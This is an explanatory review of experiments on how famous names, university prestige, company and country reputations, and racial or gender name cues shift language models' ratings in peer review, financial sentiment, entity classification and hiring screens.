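The first version of the study, from January 2025, used only 30 papers and one model, GPT-4o-mini, but it included a comparison that the later version lacks. The names it attached to the papers included those of real economists near the bottom of the top quarter in RePEc, a database that ranks economists by their work. On a 0-to-10 scale for getting past an editor's first check, the same papers scored 0.378 points higher under leading economists' names than under these lower-ranked economists' names. Papers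 under random names scored no lower than those under the lower-ranked economists' names. A respectable but little-known publishing career therefore seems not to have raised scores, perhaps because the model did not recognize the names.

A leading economist's name raised the chance of a recommendation to accept the paper with at most very minor revisions by about 1.5 percentage points. The advantage persisted when the prompt listed the standards of a top journal and mentioned that work by well-known authors tends to receive more attention and scrutiny. Pataranutaporn and colleagues regard the remark about well-known authors as an implicit instruction to be careful, though a model could also treat it as a hint that fame matters.

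Fame can sway human reviewers much more. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a field experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent potential reviewers a finance manuscript co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When only the little-known researcher's name appeared, 65% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 23% when only the laureate's did. The two studies used different papers and scales, so they don't establish that models are fairer than people. But they suggest that a model's response to fame in peer review is no reason to assume a human would do better.

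### Reputation without a name

A famous name can affect a rating only if the model recognizes it and then gives weight to the person's reputation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, tested the second step alone, on more recent models. They added a description of the author, instead of a name, to 600 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The descriptions ranged from a less established researcher with few publications to "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations".

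Four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the same paper higher with the more favorable description. The increase ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and was 0.5 for Claude Opus 5. The average across models is uncertain, because the study reports a gap of about 0.3 in one comparison and about 0.2 in another for what seems to be the same setup. The direction of the effect was the same with all three prompts, and whether the models saw only the abstract or the main text.

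These models were responding to information in the prompt, so their responses aren't evidence of recall. But a current model that connects a name with a heavily cited scientist may have much the same information without being given the description. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether such a model would give that information the same weight.

Other peer-review studies have found no effect of who wrote the paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL gave manuscripts an average score of 7.43 with no author shown, 7.44 under high-prestige identities and 7.38 under low-prestige ones. Pixtral-Large's corresponding averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The paper presents this as a result about affiliation, so it may reveal little about famous people. Affiliation can matter in other models. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used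 invented authors and found that university prestige was the strongest cue for GPT-4o-mini.

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o score 276 finance papers with the real names left on. Higher scores predicted publication in a leading journal, even after the researchers accounted for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts. They reasonably conclude that the model was responding to more than the title page, but the result does not rule out a name effect. The authors' standing did not predict publication in this sample, so a few extra points for famous authors would mostly have added noise to the model's predictions. Detecting those points would require scoring the same paper under different names.

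### Celebrity names in a hiring choice

The experiment closest to hiring found little sign that fame helped. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models lists of 20 names, ten common in mainland China and ten common in Taiwan. They provided no résumés, told the models that all the employees had similar abilities, and asked them to choose one by the qualifications their names suggested. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often than mainland ones.

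One frequently chosen name, Wang Jun Kai, belongs to a celebrity, so the researchers checked whether fame could explain the models' choices. They counted how often each of the study's 352 names appeared in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and compared those counts with how often each model chose the name. Most models showed no significant relationship. ChatGLM-2, a Chinese model, had a weak tendency to choose names that were more common online, while Baichuan-2 chose two celebrity names less often than chance would predict. Preferences for particular written characters explained some of the models' choices better than fame did. For example, nearly all of ChatGLM-2's favorites had the surname Li.

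This is evidence against a simple rule that models prefer the names they have seen most. But it is a weak test of fame, because the researchers took the names from official lists of the most popular ones. Each name belongs to many people, so a high count online could come from one singer or from thousands of unrelated people. The correlation with web frequency could also be close to zero if a model favored names associated with admired people and avoided those associated with disgraced ones.

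None of these experiments gave a model a complete job application, loan file or legal case under the name of a real public figure. The evidence that a famous name changes how a model judges a full document therefore comes mainly from experiments with academic papers. An economist's reputation is at least somewhat relevant to the quality of a paper, so it is natural for a model to use it. The effect might be smaller for a mortgage application from a musician's namesake, because the musician's reputation has no bearing on the application.

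### How a recognized name changes the reading of evidence

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it processes text, have found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, separate from its final answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found that this activity differs measurably when a model processes a name, depending on whether it knows the person or thing named. When they changed the activity, they changed whether the model answered a question about the entity or declined. This suggests a possible source of invented biographies. If something about an unknown name triggers the activity associated with known names, the model may answer even though it has no information about the person.

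The question in that work was about the named entity itself, unlike in screening. An experiment with LLaMA 3.1 8B came closer to screening by using the name of Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary. She was the first person in the United States identified as a symptomless carrier of typhoid, and the authorities forced her into quarantine. She died in 1938, so any cook with that name in a present-day file would be a different person.

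The experimenter described a fictional disease outbreak and asked the model whether the information was enough to justify public health action, yes or no. The disease was typhoid or cholera. The suspected source was a cook, waiter or carpenter, with or without symptoms, and with a positive, negative or unknown laboratory result. Each version appeared with the name Mary Mallon, with three misspellings of her surname (Mallan, Mallen and Mallun), and with 33 common American names.

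When no name was given, the model responded sensibly to the evidence. It was more likely to answer yes after a positive test than a negative one, and more likely for a cook than for a carpenter. Ordinary names and misspellings changed its answers very little. The name "Mary Mallon" made a yes more likely, but the model still distinguished strong evidence from weak.

The size of this shift is hard to judge from probabilities alone, because the same push moves an uncertain answer further than a nearly certain one. The experimenter therefore used log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. Suppose a name always adds 1 to the log odds. A probability of 50% would rise to 73%, while one of 5% would rise only to about 12.5%, even though the name has the same influence in both cases. Let L(x, n) be the log odds for file x under name n. The effect of recognizing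 Mallon is then:

recognition effect = L(x, Mallon) − average of L(x, misspelled names)

This number varied between files, so recognition did not simply add a fixed amount of suspicion. It was largest when the laboratory result was positive and smallest when the result was negative, sometimes almost zero. For cholera, it was larger when the person had symptoms, as one might expect. For typhoid, it was larger for a cook without symptoms than for one with them, which makes little medical sense but matches the real Mary Mallon's story. The name's influence therefore seems to have depended both on how strong the evidence was and on how closely the file resembled the model's stored information about her.

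The experimenter also traced the effect through the model's 32 layers, the successive stages of its calculation. He or she ran the model on "Mallon" and "Mallan", then copied the internal activity at one position from the second run into the first. In the first six layers, replacing the activity at "on", the last piece of the name, removed the whole effect. By layer 17, more than 90% of the effect had reached the position where the model produces its answer, and by layer 26 all of it had. After that, replacing activity at earlier positions in the text did not change the result.

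The name may also have changed how the model interpreted the question. When the experimenter asked it to explain "public health actions" in the typhoid case, its answers for ordinary names depended on the test result. It listed investigating the household first if the test was negative and isolating the cook first if it was positive. For Mary Mallon, it listed isolating the cook first whatever the result. A yes could therefore mean something more drastic for her than for anyone else. This part of the experiment was a brief exploration, so this interpretation is better treated as a hypothesis.

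The experiment used one small model and one exceptionally distinctive person, Mallon. The name of John Snow, the physician famous for tracing a cholera outbreak to a London water pump, had a much weaker effect, possibly because it is more common. Preliminary tests suggested that two other small models also responded to Mallon's name. When the experimenter moved her name to a story about a data breach, the effect was much smaller and harder to interpret.

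LLaMA responded to "Mallan" as it would to an unknown name, but misspellings may be less useful as controls in the newer models that Wang and Song tested, which often recognized a name despite a changed letter. Such models might also show the effect for people whose names only resemble a famous one.

If the pattern holds more widely, the individual part of a name effect varies with the job and the rest of the application, so measuring it once for each name is not enough. A man who shares his name with a convicted embezzler might get normal scores when he applies to be a gardener and lower ones when he applies to be a bookkeeper, especially if his file has an unexplained gap. A tester who tried his name only on the gardening application would miss the lower scores.

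## Experiments with companies, universities and countries

A résumé names employers, a university and a city as well as the applicant, and a business-loan application names the company that wants the loan. Models usually store far more information about these organizations and places than about an ordinary applicant, so the reputation of an organization or place can affect the assessment even when the model has no information about the applicant. Replacing the applicant's name with PERSON_1 leaves the other names in place.

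### How the largest audit works

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran what appears to be the largest test of this kind in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 classification tasks, with an X in place of a name. Depending on the task, they replaced the X with the name of each of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies, or 228 countries and territories. Sixteen models then classified the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, using four versions of the prompt, producing 1.9 billion data points in total.

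Each sentence should contain enough information to determine the correct label. In one sentence, X circulates an ambitious policy plan but can't support its funding claims when partners ask for verification. The correct label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria. If the model's output depends on the country, the model is using information from outside the sentence.

The audit uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the possible labels, so it can detect a shift too small to change the answer. Each label has a weight, with higher weights for more favorable labels. For entity e (a politician, company or country) in sentence j:

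raw score s(e, j) = sum of (weight of label × probability of label)

normalized score = [s(e, j) − μ] ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores of all the entities in the same sentence. An entity's score for a task is the average of its normalized scores over all the sentences, and its overall score is the average of its task scores.

This example uses the audit's weights of 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". The probabilities, average and standard deviation are invented.

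| | Sweden | Algeria |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "credible" | 12% | 6% |
| Raw score | 2 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88 = 1.12 | 2 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.94 = 1.06 |
| Average of all countries | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Normalized score | +2 | −1 |

The normalized scores are three standard deviations apart, yet the model would label both countries "not credible", so a large score doesn't necessarily mean a different decision. The scores are also relative, averaging zero across all entities in every sentence. Sweden's +2 therefore means that the model treated it more favorably than other countries, but not necessarily more favorably than a sentence with no country in it.

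To check whether artificial sentences give the same results as real ones, the researchers took news sentences, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements from existing collections. They masked the name in each and had GPT-5.1 rewrite details that could reveal it, such as gender or a specific policy. They then compared each entity's scores on the real and artificial texts. For Llama-3-70B, the correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. The lowest correlation they reported for any model was 0.57. A name's score therefore depends fairly little on whether the sentence is real or artificial. The check covers only short texts, so the effect might be weaker or stronger in a longer document, such as a ten-page loan file.

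The correct labels are also less certain than the design implies. The models' average F1 score was 0.87 on the credibility task, which has two labels, but only 0.38 on a task with six labels for the severity of a company's violation. Careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence describes a "moderate" or a "major" violation. If a model uses its knowledge of the company to choose between them, that is easier to defend than contradicting the text, because the text leaves the answer unclear.

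### Which names gained and lost

The scores describe the models' tendencies and are not evidence of how credible, competent or law-abiding the politicians, companies and countries are. The table gives some of the main differences. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. The "Global South" is a loose term for the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia.

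| Groups compared | Average scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist and left-leaning politicians, right-wing and far-right politicians | 0.040, −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Female politicians, male politicians | 0.075, −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western industrialized countries, Global South | 0.277, −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies, Global South companies | 0.045, −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Retail companies, other companies | 0.054, −0.006 | 0.52 |

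The values of d make the differences between groups look larger than the averages do. Left-leaning and right-leaning politicians differ on average by only about 0.09 of the standard deviation between names in a single sentence. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the noise, so d measures how consistently the groups differ, not how much a name changes a single judgment.

Some individual names had much larger scores. Among countries, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Google scored +0.82, while PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, scored −0.59. Jacinda Ardern had the highest score of any politician (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). Most names barely changed accuracy, but North Korea's F1 score was 0.10 below average overall and 0.16 below on the credibility task. A favorable reputation didn't improve accuracy. Alexei Navalny had one of the most positive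 scores, but his F1 score was 0.03 below average.

Individual recall probably doesn't explain all of the politicians' scores. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the pairs of politicians whom the models treated most alike mostly shared a first name, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. The researchers think that models rely on the name itself when they have little information about the person. If so, some of the advantage for female politicians may come from group inference, which the models could make about any woman.

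The effect of a name also depended on the task, and sometimes reversed from one task to another. Models scored far-right politicians lower than others on the intent behind a policy, but slightly higher on leadership. They associated European companies with good products but also with more serious rule-breaking, while the opposite was true of African companies. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on the fourth, which concerned breaches of international law. An employer's name could therefore help an applicant when a model rates the quality of their experience, but hurt them when the model looks for compliance risks.

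### Model size, instruction tuning and language

Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones. The average absolute score was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones (d = 0.29). This fits Staufer's finding that larger models had learned stronger associations.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, had the opposite effect. The paper reports an average bias of 0.432 before tuning and 0.346 after, with a d of 0.09, which is negligible on the researchers' scale. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also reports the same two averages, with a different d, for a comparison between languages. But in comparisons between tuned and untuned versions of two Qwen3 models, tuning also made the biases smaller, though it did not reverse them.

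Commercial screening tools typically use models that are both large and heavily tuned, so these two results don't show whether such tools would be better or worse than the 16 models in the audit. Those models were all open-weight and released between December 2023 and April 2025.

With prompts in Russian and Chinese, the biases were less than half as large as in English, but they favored the same kinds of entities. Russian and Chinese names did slightly worse in their own languages than in English.

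### Company names in financial text

Finance researchers have a simpler way to measure how a company's name affects a model's ratings. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate passages from Japanese earnings reports on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the company's name in the prompt.

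company-name bias = score with the name − score without it

If a passage gets a 4 with the company's name and a 3 without it, the bias is +1. This measures a name effect by leaving the name out, so no odd-looking placeholder distorts the comparison. But the measure can't separate the effect of the model's knowledge of the company from the effect of adding any company name. The researchers would need obscure or invented companies as controls to do that. The passage itself may also identify the company. The paper's sample passage mentions "the Nissan Group", and if such mentions stayed in the unnamed version, the measure would understate the bias.

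Nakagawa and colleagues also calculated how a stock's price could change if many investors relied on the same biased model. In their equation, if a share m of investors always overestimates the next price by b, and r is the interest rate on a safe investment, today's price is higher by m × b ÷ r. If a fifth of investors overestimate by 0.01 and the interest rate is 5%, a stock otherwise worth about 1 would gain 0.04. Lending could have a similar problem. A company that one loan officer misjudges can try another bank, but that won't help much if both banks use the same model.

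Glasserman and Lin (2023) ran an older, more revealing experiment in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's stock, then simulated buying the stock after good news and selling it short after bad news. They repeated the test after replacing the company's name, and products that might identify it, with "Blahblahblah".

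The experiment was designed to separate two ways in which stored knowledge could affect the result. Look-ahead bias arises in a historical test when the model's training data covers what happened next. For example, a neutral 2019 headline might announce that Google will report earnings tomorrow. A model trained on later text may classify it as bad news because that text reported poor earnings. The distraction effect is interference from general knowledge about the company. A model might classify the same headline as good news just because Google generally did well that year.

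The two effects together account for the difference that the name makes:

return with names − return without names = look-ahead bias + distraction effect

Look-ahead bias should only increase returns, because knowing the next day's price movement helps a trader. If the simulated trader does better without the names, the distraction effect must lower returns by more than any look-ahead bias raises them.

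| Headlines and period | Daily return with names | Daily return without names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web headlines, 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web headlines, October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Returns are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, so look-ahead bias was possible only in the first two rows. Removing the names increased returns in both. For Thomson Reuters, the difference was 3.10 basis points a day (the paper's text gives 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations). By the formula, distraction reduced returns by at least 3.10 basis points a day.

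After the training period, the results were less clear. Removing names seemed to help with the Thomson Reuters headlines, which covered only the large companies in the S&P 500, but not with the web headlines. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The pattern is consistent with the idea that distraction is worse for companies the model knows more about.

One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan, another drug company, for $160 billion. When the headline included the company's name, GPT-3.5 called it bad news for Allergan's stock, citing debt and the difficulty of combining the companies. Without the name, it called the headline good news. The stock rose 6% in the next trading period. Six months later, the deal collapsed and the stock fell 15%. The model may have learned about the collapse from its training text and let it influence the answer, although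 it was irrelevant to the question.

Removing names did not always make GPT-3.5 more accurate. On the web headlines from before October 2021, it gave the wrong direction 39% of the time without names and 18% of the time with them. The named version still earned less overall, partly because some of its mistakes were very costly. The average loss was 242 basis points when the named version was wrong and the anonymous version was neutral, and 97 basis points when the anonymous version was wrong and the named version was neutral. Glasserman and Lin call this a kind of overconfidence.

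When a model screens a new loan application, its training data can't include the loan's outcome, so only distraction matters. Look-ahead bias becomes a problem when a bank tests the model on old applications. If the training data showed which firms failed in 2020, the model could appear very accurate on those firms' 2019 applications and then do much worse on new ones.

### University prestige in peer review

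University prestige was the strongest cue in Howell's experiment on peer review. Howell and colleagues took ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, and disguised them until GPT-4o-mini could no longer identify the authors. They then paired each paper with every combination of 40 invented names and four real universities. Harvard and Stanford are among the most prestigious in the world, while Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, are lesser-known public universities in the same states. The model evaluated each combination 50 times under each of five prompts, acting as an editor in two and as a specialist reviewer in three. Including some anonymous versions, this produced 402,500 responses.

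Showing an author's identity reduced the reviewer's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. Only 500 of the 80,500 responses to each prompt were anonymous, so this comparison is less certain than the total suggests. Authors at the less prestigious universities were 0.5 points more likely to get a recommendation to reject than those at Harvard or Stanford. This gap is smaller than the 1.7-point reduction, so even they seem to have done better than anonymous authors.

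Low prestige also reduced quality scores, by about 1.0% from the editor and 0.6% from the reviewer. Because the study made many comparisons, some would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. These results survived:

- The editor gave lower scores to papers from less prestigious universities in all three fields, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences.
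- The reviewer did so in the physical sciences, by 0.5%.
- The disadvantage of women relative to men was greater at the less prestigious universities. The difference was 0.6% in reviewer scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject.

The evidence for a general effect of prestige on rejections is much weaker. Its p-value was 0.045 before any correction, and the effect was not significant within any single field.

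The effects are small, but the papers had already passed review at a selective journal and were rarely close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline work, which seems likely, though they didn't test it. The model they used was also small and dates from July 2024. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models still respond to an author's standing when the prompt describes it, but that doesn't show how those models would respond to a university's name, such as "Bridgewater State", without a description.

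In another experiment, language models were less sensitive to a university's prestige than people were, though the comparison is rough. In studies of an imagined murder trial, people rated a death sentence about 1.5 points more likely when an expert witness came from a moderately prestigious university than from a highly prestigious one. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports a difference of 0.3 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale for two versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek V3.1.

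### Country, income and academic status

Models can also favor applicants because they come from a poor country. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request. The researchers then made the models choose between two requesters of the same academic rank, one from a Global South country and one from a richer Global North country. The main test used 80 Global South countries and 32 Global North countries.

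| Model | Chose the Global South requester | Estimate if both countries had equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models responded mostly to poverty. When the Global South country was ten times richer, its odds of being chosen were nine to ten times lower. These models nearly always picked requesters from Ethiopia or Rwanda over those from the Global North, but usually not those from Qatar. The two small models favored the Global North regardless of the other country's income. Their explanations mentioned strong academic traditions and research networks, while the large models' explanations mentioned limited resources and barriers to access. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal how they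 chose.

In a second test, the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor from the same country. GPT-4o picked the PhD candidate in all but one decision. Claude usually did the same when the request was for an article or dataset, but it chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for the professor's CV. The requesters' region had little effect on these choices.

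There seems to be no general rule about which countries benefit. The large models favored poorer countries, while in the entity audit Western countries did better and larger models had stronger biases. But the tasks were very different, and associating a country with scarce resources can help someone who asks for a free article and hurt someone who asks for a loan. The models also differed, and AlDahoul and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effects of size, safety training and training text. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), 18 models rated applicants for credit, jobs and rental housing, and whether Western citizenship helped or hurt an applicant depended on the model and setting.

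The pilot suggests that an audit asking for a yes or no on each applicant separately might find no effect of country, even if country strongly affects how a system ranks the same applicants against each other. The order of the options also mattered. Llama chose the first person listed in 95% of cases when that person came from the Global North and in 55% when the order was reversed, so the percentages in the table average over both orders. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of its responses, typically on the grounds that a choice based on nationality would be discriminatory.

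Gemma apparently often confused the country of Georgia with the American state of the same name. When it chose the requester from Georgia, 40% of its explanations mentioned that the person was nearby, compared with 9% for requesters from the rest of the Global South. The confusion may have helped Georgian requesters, since Georgia was one of only two Global South countries whose requesters Gemma chose more than half the time.

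### Schools, employers and addresses on a résumé

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of school names on résumés. The researchers used 400 real pairs of résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupational groups. In each résumé, they replaced the school with an Ivy League school, a historically Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known college, and they also varied the applicant's name. Twelve models scored from 1 to 10 how well each résumé matched the job.

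School names affected scores in more occupations than gender or race did, but graduates of prestigious schools did not consistently score higher. LLaMA-1 scored graduates of historically Black colleges up to 0.46 points higher than Ivy League graduates, while one version of Yi scored them up to 0.28 points lower. For GPT-4o, the differences were almost all zero. LLaMA 3.1 showed school effects in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for its predecessor. A historically Black college or a women's college also suggests the applicant's race or gender, so these comparisons combine the effect of the school's reputation with the effect of the applicant's inferred race or gender.

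Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate a university's prestige from its country. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored otherwise identical candidates from 0 to 10 for research jobs, business loans, scholarships and other awards. These are the average scores by university:

| | United States | Latin America |
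|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT, 7.76 | UNAM (Mexico), 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State, 7.47 | University of Guayaquil (Ecuador), 7.45 |

High prestige added 0.19 points, averaged over the two locations, and an American university added 0.13, averaged over the two levels of prestige. For business loans alone, each added more than a quarter of a point, although it is hard to see why a borrower's university should matter much. The direct comparison between UNAM and Framingham State was inconclusive. Changing the candidate's name among John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan made no significant difference, but with only one name per group, this is weak evidence that names don't matter.

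All these differences are small enough to affect only applicants near a cutoff. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of short cases that differed only in a sign of prestige, such as "MIT" or "State University". The decision changed in 10.9% of the hiring pairs and 22.6% of the finance pairs. The average over ten kinds of decision was 5.8%, barely above the roughly 5% that changed after a trivial rewording. The hiring figure represents only about a dozen changed decisions in about 110 pairs. Some of the finance pairs replaced a leading bank's analyst with an amateur investor's blog, and it is reasonable to trust those sources differently.

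Tests that change only the employer, or only the home address, are hard to find. The entity audit suggests that a company's reputation could affect an applicant who worked there, but its test sentences were about the company itself. A proper test would keep the job title, dates and duties the same and compare a well-known employer with an obscure one of similar size in the same industry. It should report results for admired and disgraced employers separately. A test of addresses would need to compare neighborhoods equally far from the job.

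### When reputation is real information

Someone could reply that much of this is just good judgment. Selective universities admit people with strong grades, and a demanding employer has already screened its staff. When a file leaves doubt about an applicant, it makes sense to use what is generally true of people with the same background. A simple version of this reasoning is:

best estimate = w × (what the file shows) + (1 − w) × (average for people from that school)

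The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it rises as the file becomes more informative. Suppose two applicants' files both suggest an ability of 80, and their schools' averages are 75 and 65. The estimates are 77.5 and 72.5 if the files are thin and w is 0.5, but 79.5 and 78.5 if the files are detailed and w is 0.9. A reasonable evaluator should therefore rely less on reputation as the direct evidence improves.

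One result from Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache fits this pattern. MIT candidates scored 0.53 points higher than Guayaquil candidates when the candidates' publication was in an obscure journal, but only 0.15 points higher when it was in *Nature*. The researchers note that the smaller gap could be a ceiling effect, because scores near 8 had less room to rise. Leyva-Vázquez edits the obscure journal, and its name may have affected the scores for reasons other than prestige.

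Howell and colleagues reject the defense for their own experiment. They argue that because the manuscripts were identical, the university provided no further information about the work. This is mostly convincing for originality or clarity, which a reviewer can judge from the text, but less so for whether the authors collected their data carefully, which no reviewer can see. However, their other evidence shows that what a model has learned about a university can be wrong. They had a related OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented academics. It gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford than to those at the less prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions.

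The best way to settle the question is to check whether judgments become more accurate when the prompt includes the name. The entity audit can't test this fairly, because its sentences were meant to contain everything needed for the judgment. Glasserman and Lin could check judgments against later stock prices. In the period before October 2021, trades based on GPT-3.5's judgments made more money when the names were removed. A newer model might use the same knowledge better. For hiring, the equivalent test would score applicants with and without the names of their schools and employers, then compare both sets of scores with how well those people later did the job.

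Even if the names improved accuracy, an employer might have good reasons to exclude some of them. A university's reputation at least reflects something the applicant did. A home address is very weak evidence of whether someone can do a job, but it can reveal a lot about their income and race.

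## Name-swap audits of hiring

Most of the evidence on names in automated hiring comes from name-swap audits. Researchers give a model the same application under different names, usually one common among white Americans and one common among Black Americans, and compare its decisions. This is a good way to measure how the group a name suggests affects those decisions. But the audits use ordinary names and average over many of them, so they provide little evidence about how a model treats applicants it recognizes or mistakes for someone else.

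### The method before language models

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004. They sent invented résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names like Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with names like Lakisha and Jamal, according to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of this line of research.

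In a much larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to about 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They usually sent eight applications per job, four with white names and four with Black names. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

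On average, these employers contacted men and women equally often, because companies that favored men offset those that favored women. The gap between men's and women's contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

Kline and colleagues counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people with that name were of one race, then took the most common such names among people born from 1974 to 1979. They used only surnames shared by at least 10,000 Americans. Combining these gave about 500 full names for each race and gender. The names signal race well, and most are probably too common to bring any one person to mind.

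A human employer would notice two identical résumés, so Kline and colleagues had to vary the schools and past jobs at random. A model normally keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can give it the same file twice, changing only the name.

### The callback gap and McNemar's test

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a white name and the other a Black name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The prompt included the company, job title, location and posting date but no list of duties, so the models had less to judge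 applicants against than a real screening tool would.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. These pairs add nothing to the difference between the groups. In 953 pairs only the applicant with the white name advanced, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name did. The callback gap is the difference between these two counts as a percentage of all pairs:

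callback gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 × 100 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether a split this uneven could be luck. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be equally likely to favor either applicant, like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. Let b and c be the two counts. The test statistic is:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

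Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 185.6 is very strong evidence of a gap. For GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, the counts were 871 and 904, which give a statistic of 0.58. That is consistent with chance.

The test treats every pair as independent, although four pairs came from each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times. This gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and did not change any of their main conclusions.

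The paper describes GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the human gap, which it puts at 1.6 points, citing Kline and colleagues. The main figure in Kline and colleagues' study is 2.1 points, which makes the two gaps almost equal. But the gaps arose in very different conditions, because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants. It rejected about 8% of applicants with white names and 10% of those with Black names, so a Black name made rejection about a quarter more likely.

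### Results for the newer models

The other 13 models date from 2024 to 2026. In the table, positive gaps favor white or male names, negative gaps favor Black or female names, and "n.s." means the gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column gives the share of Black–white pairs in which the two applicants got different answers, based on counts that Gao and colleagues report.

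| Model | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 8.1% |
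| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not reported | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
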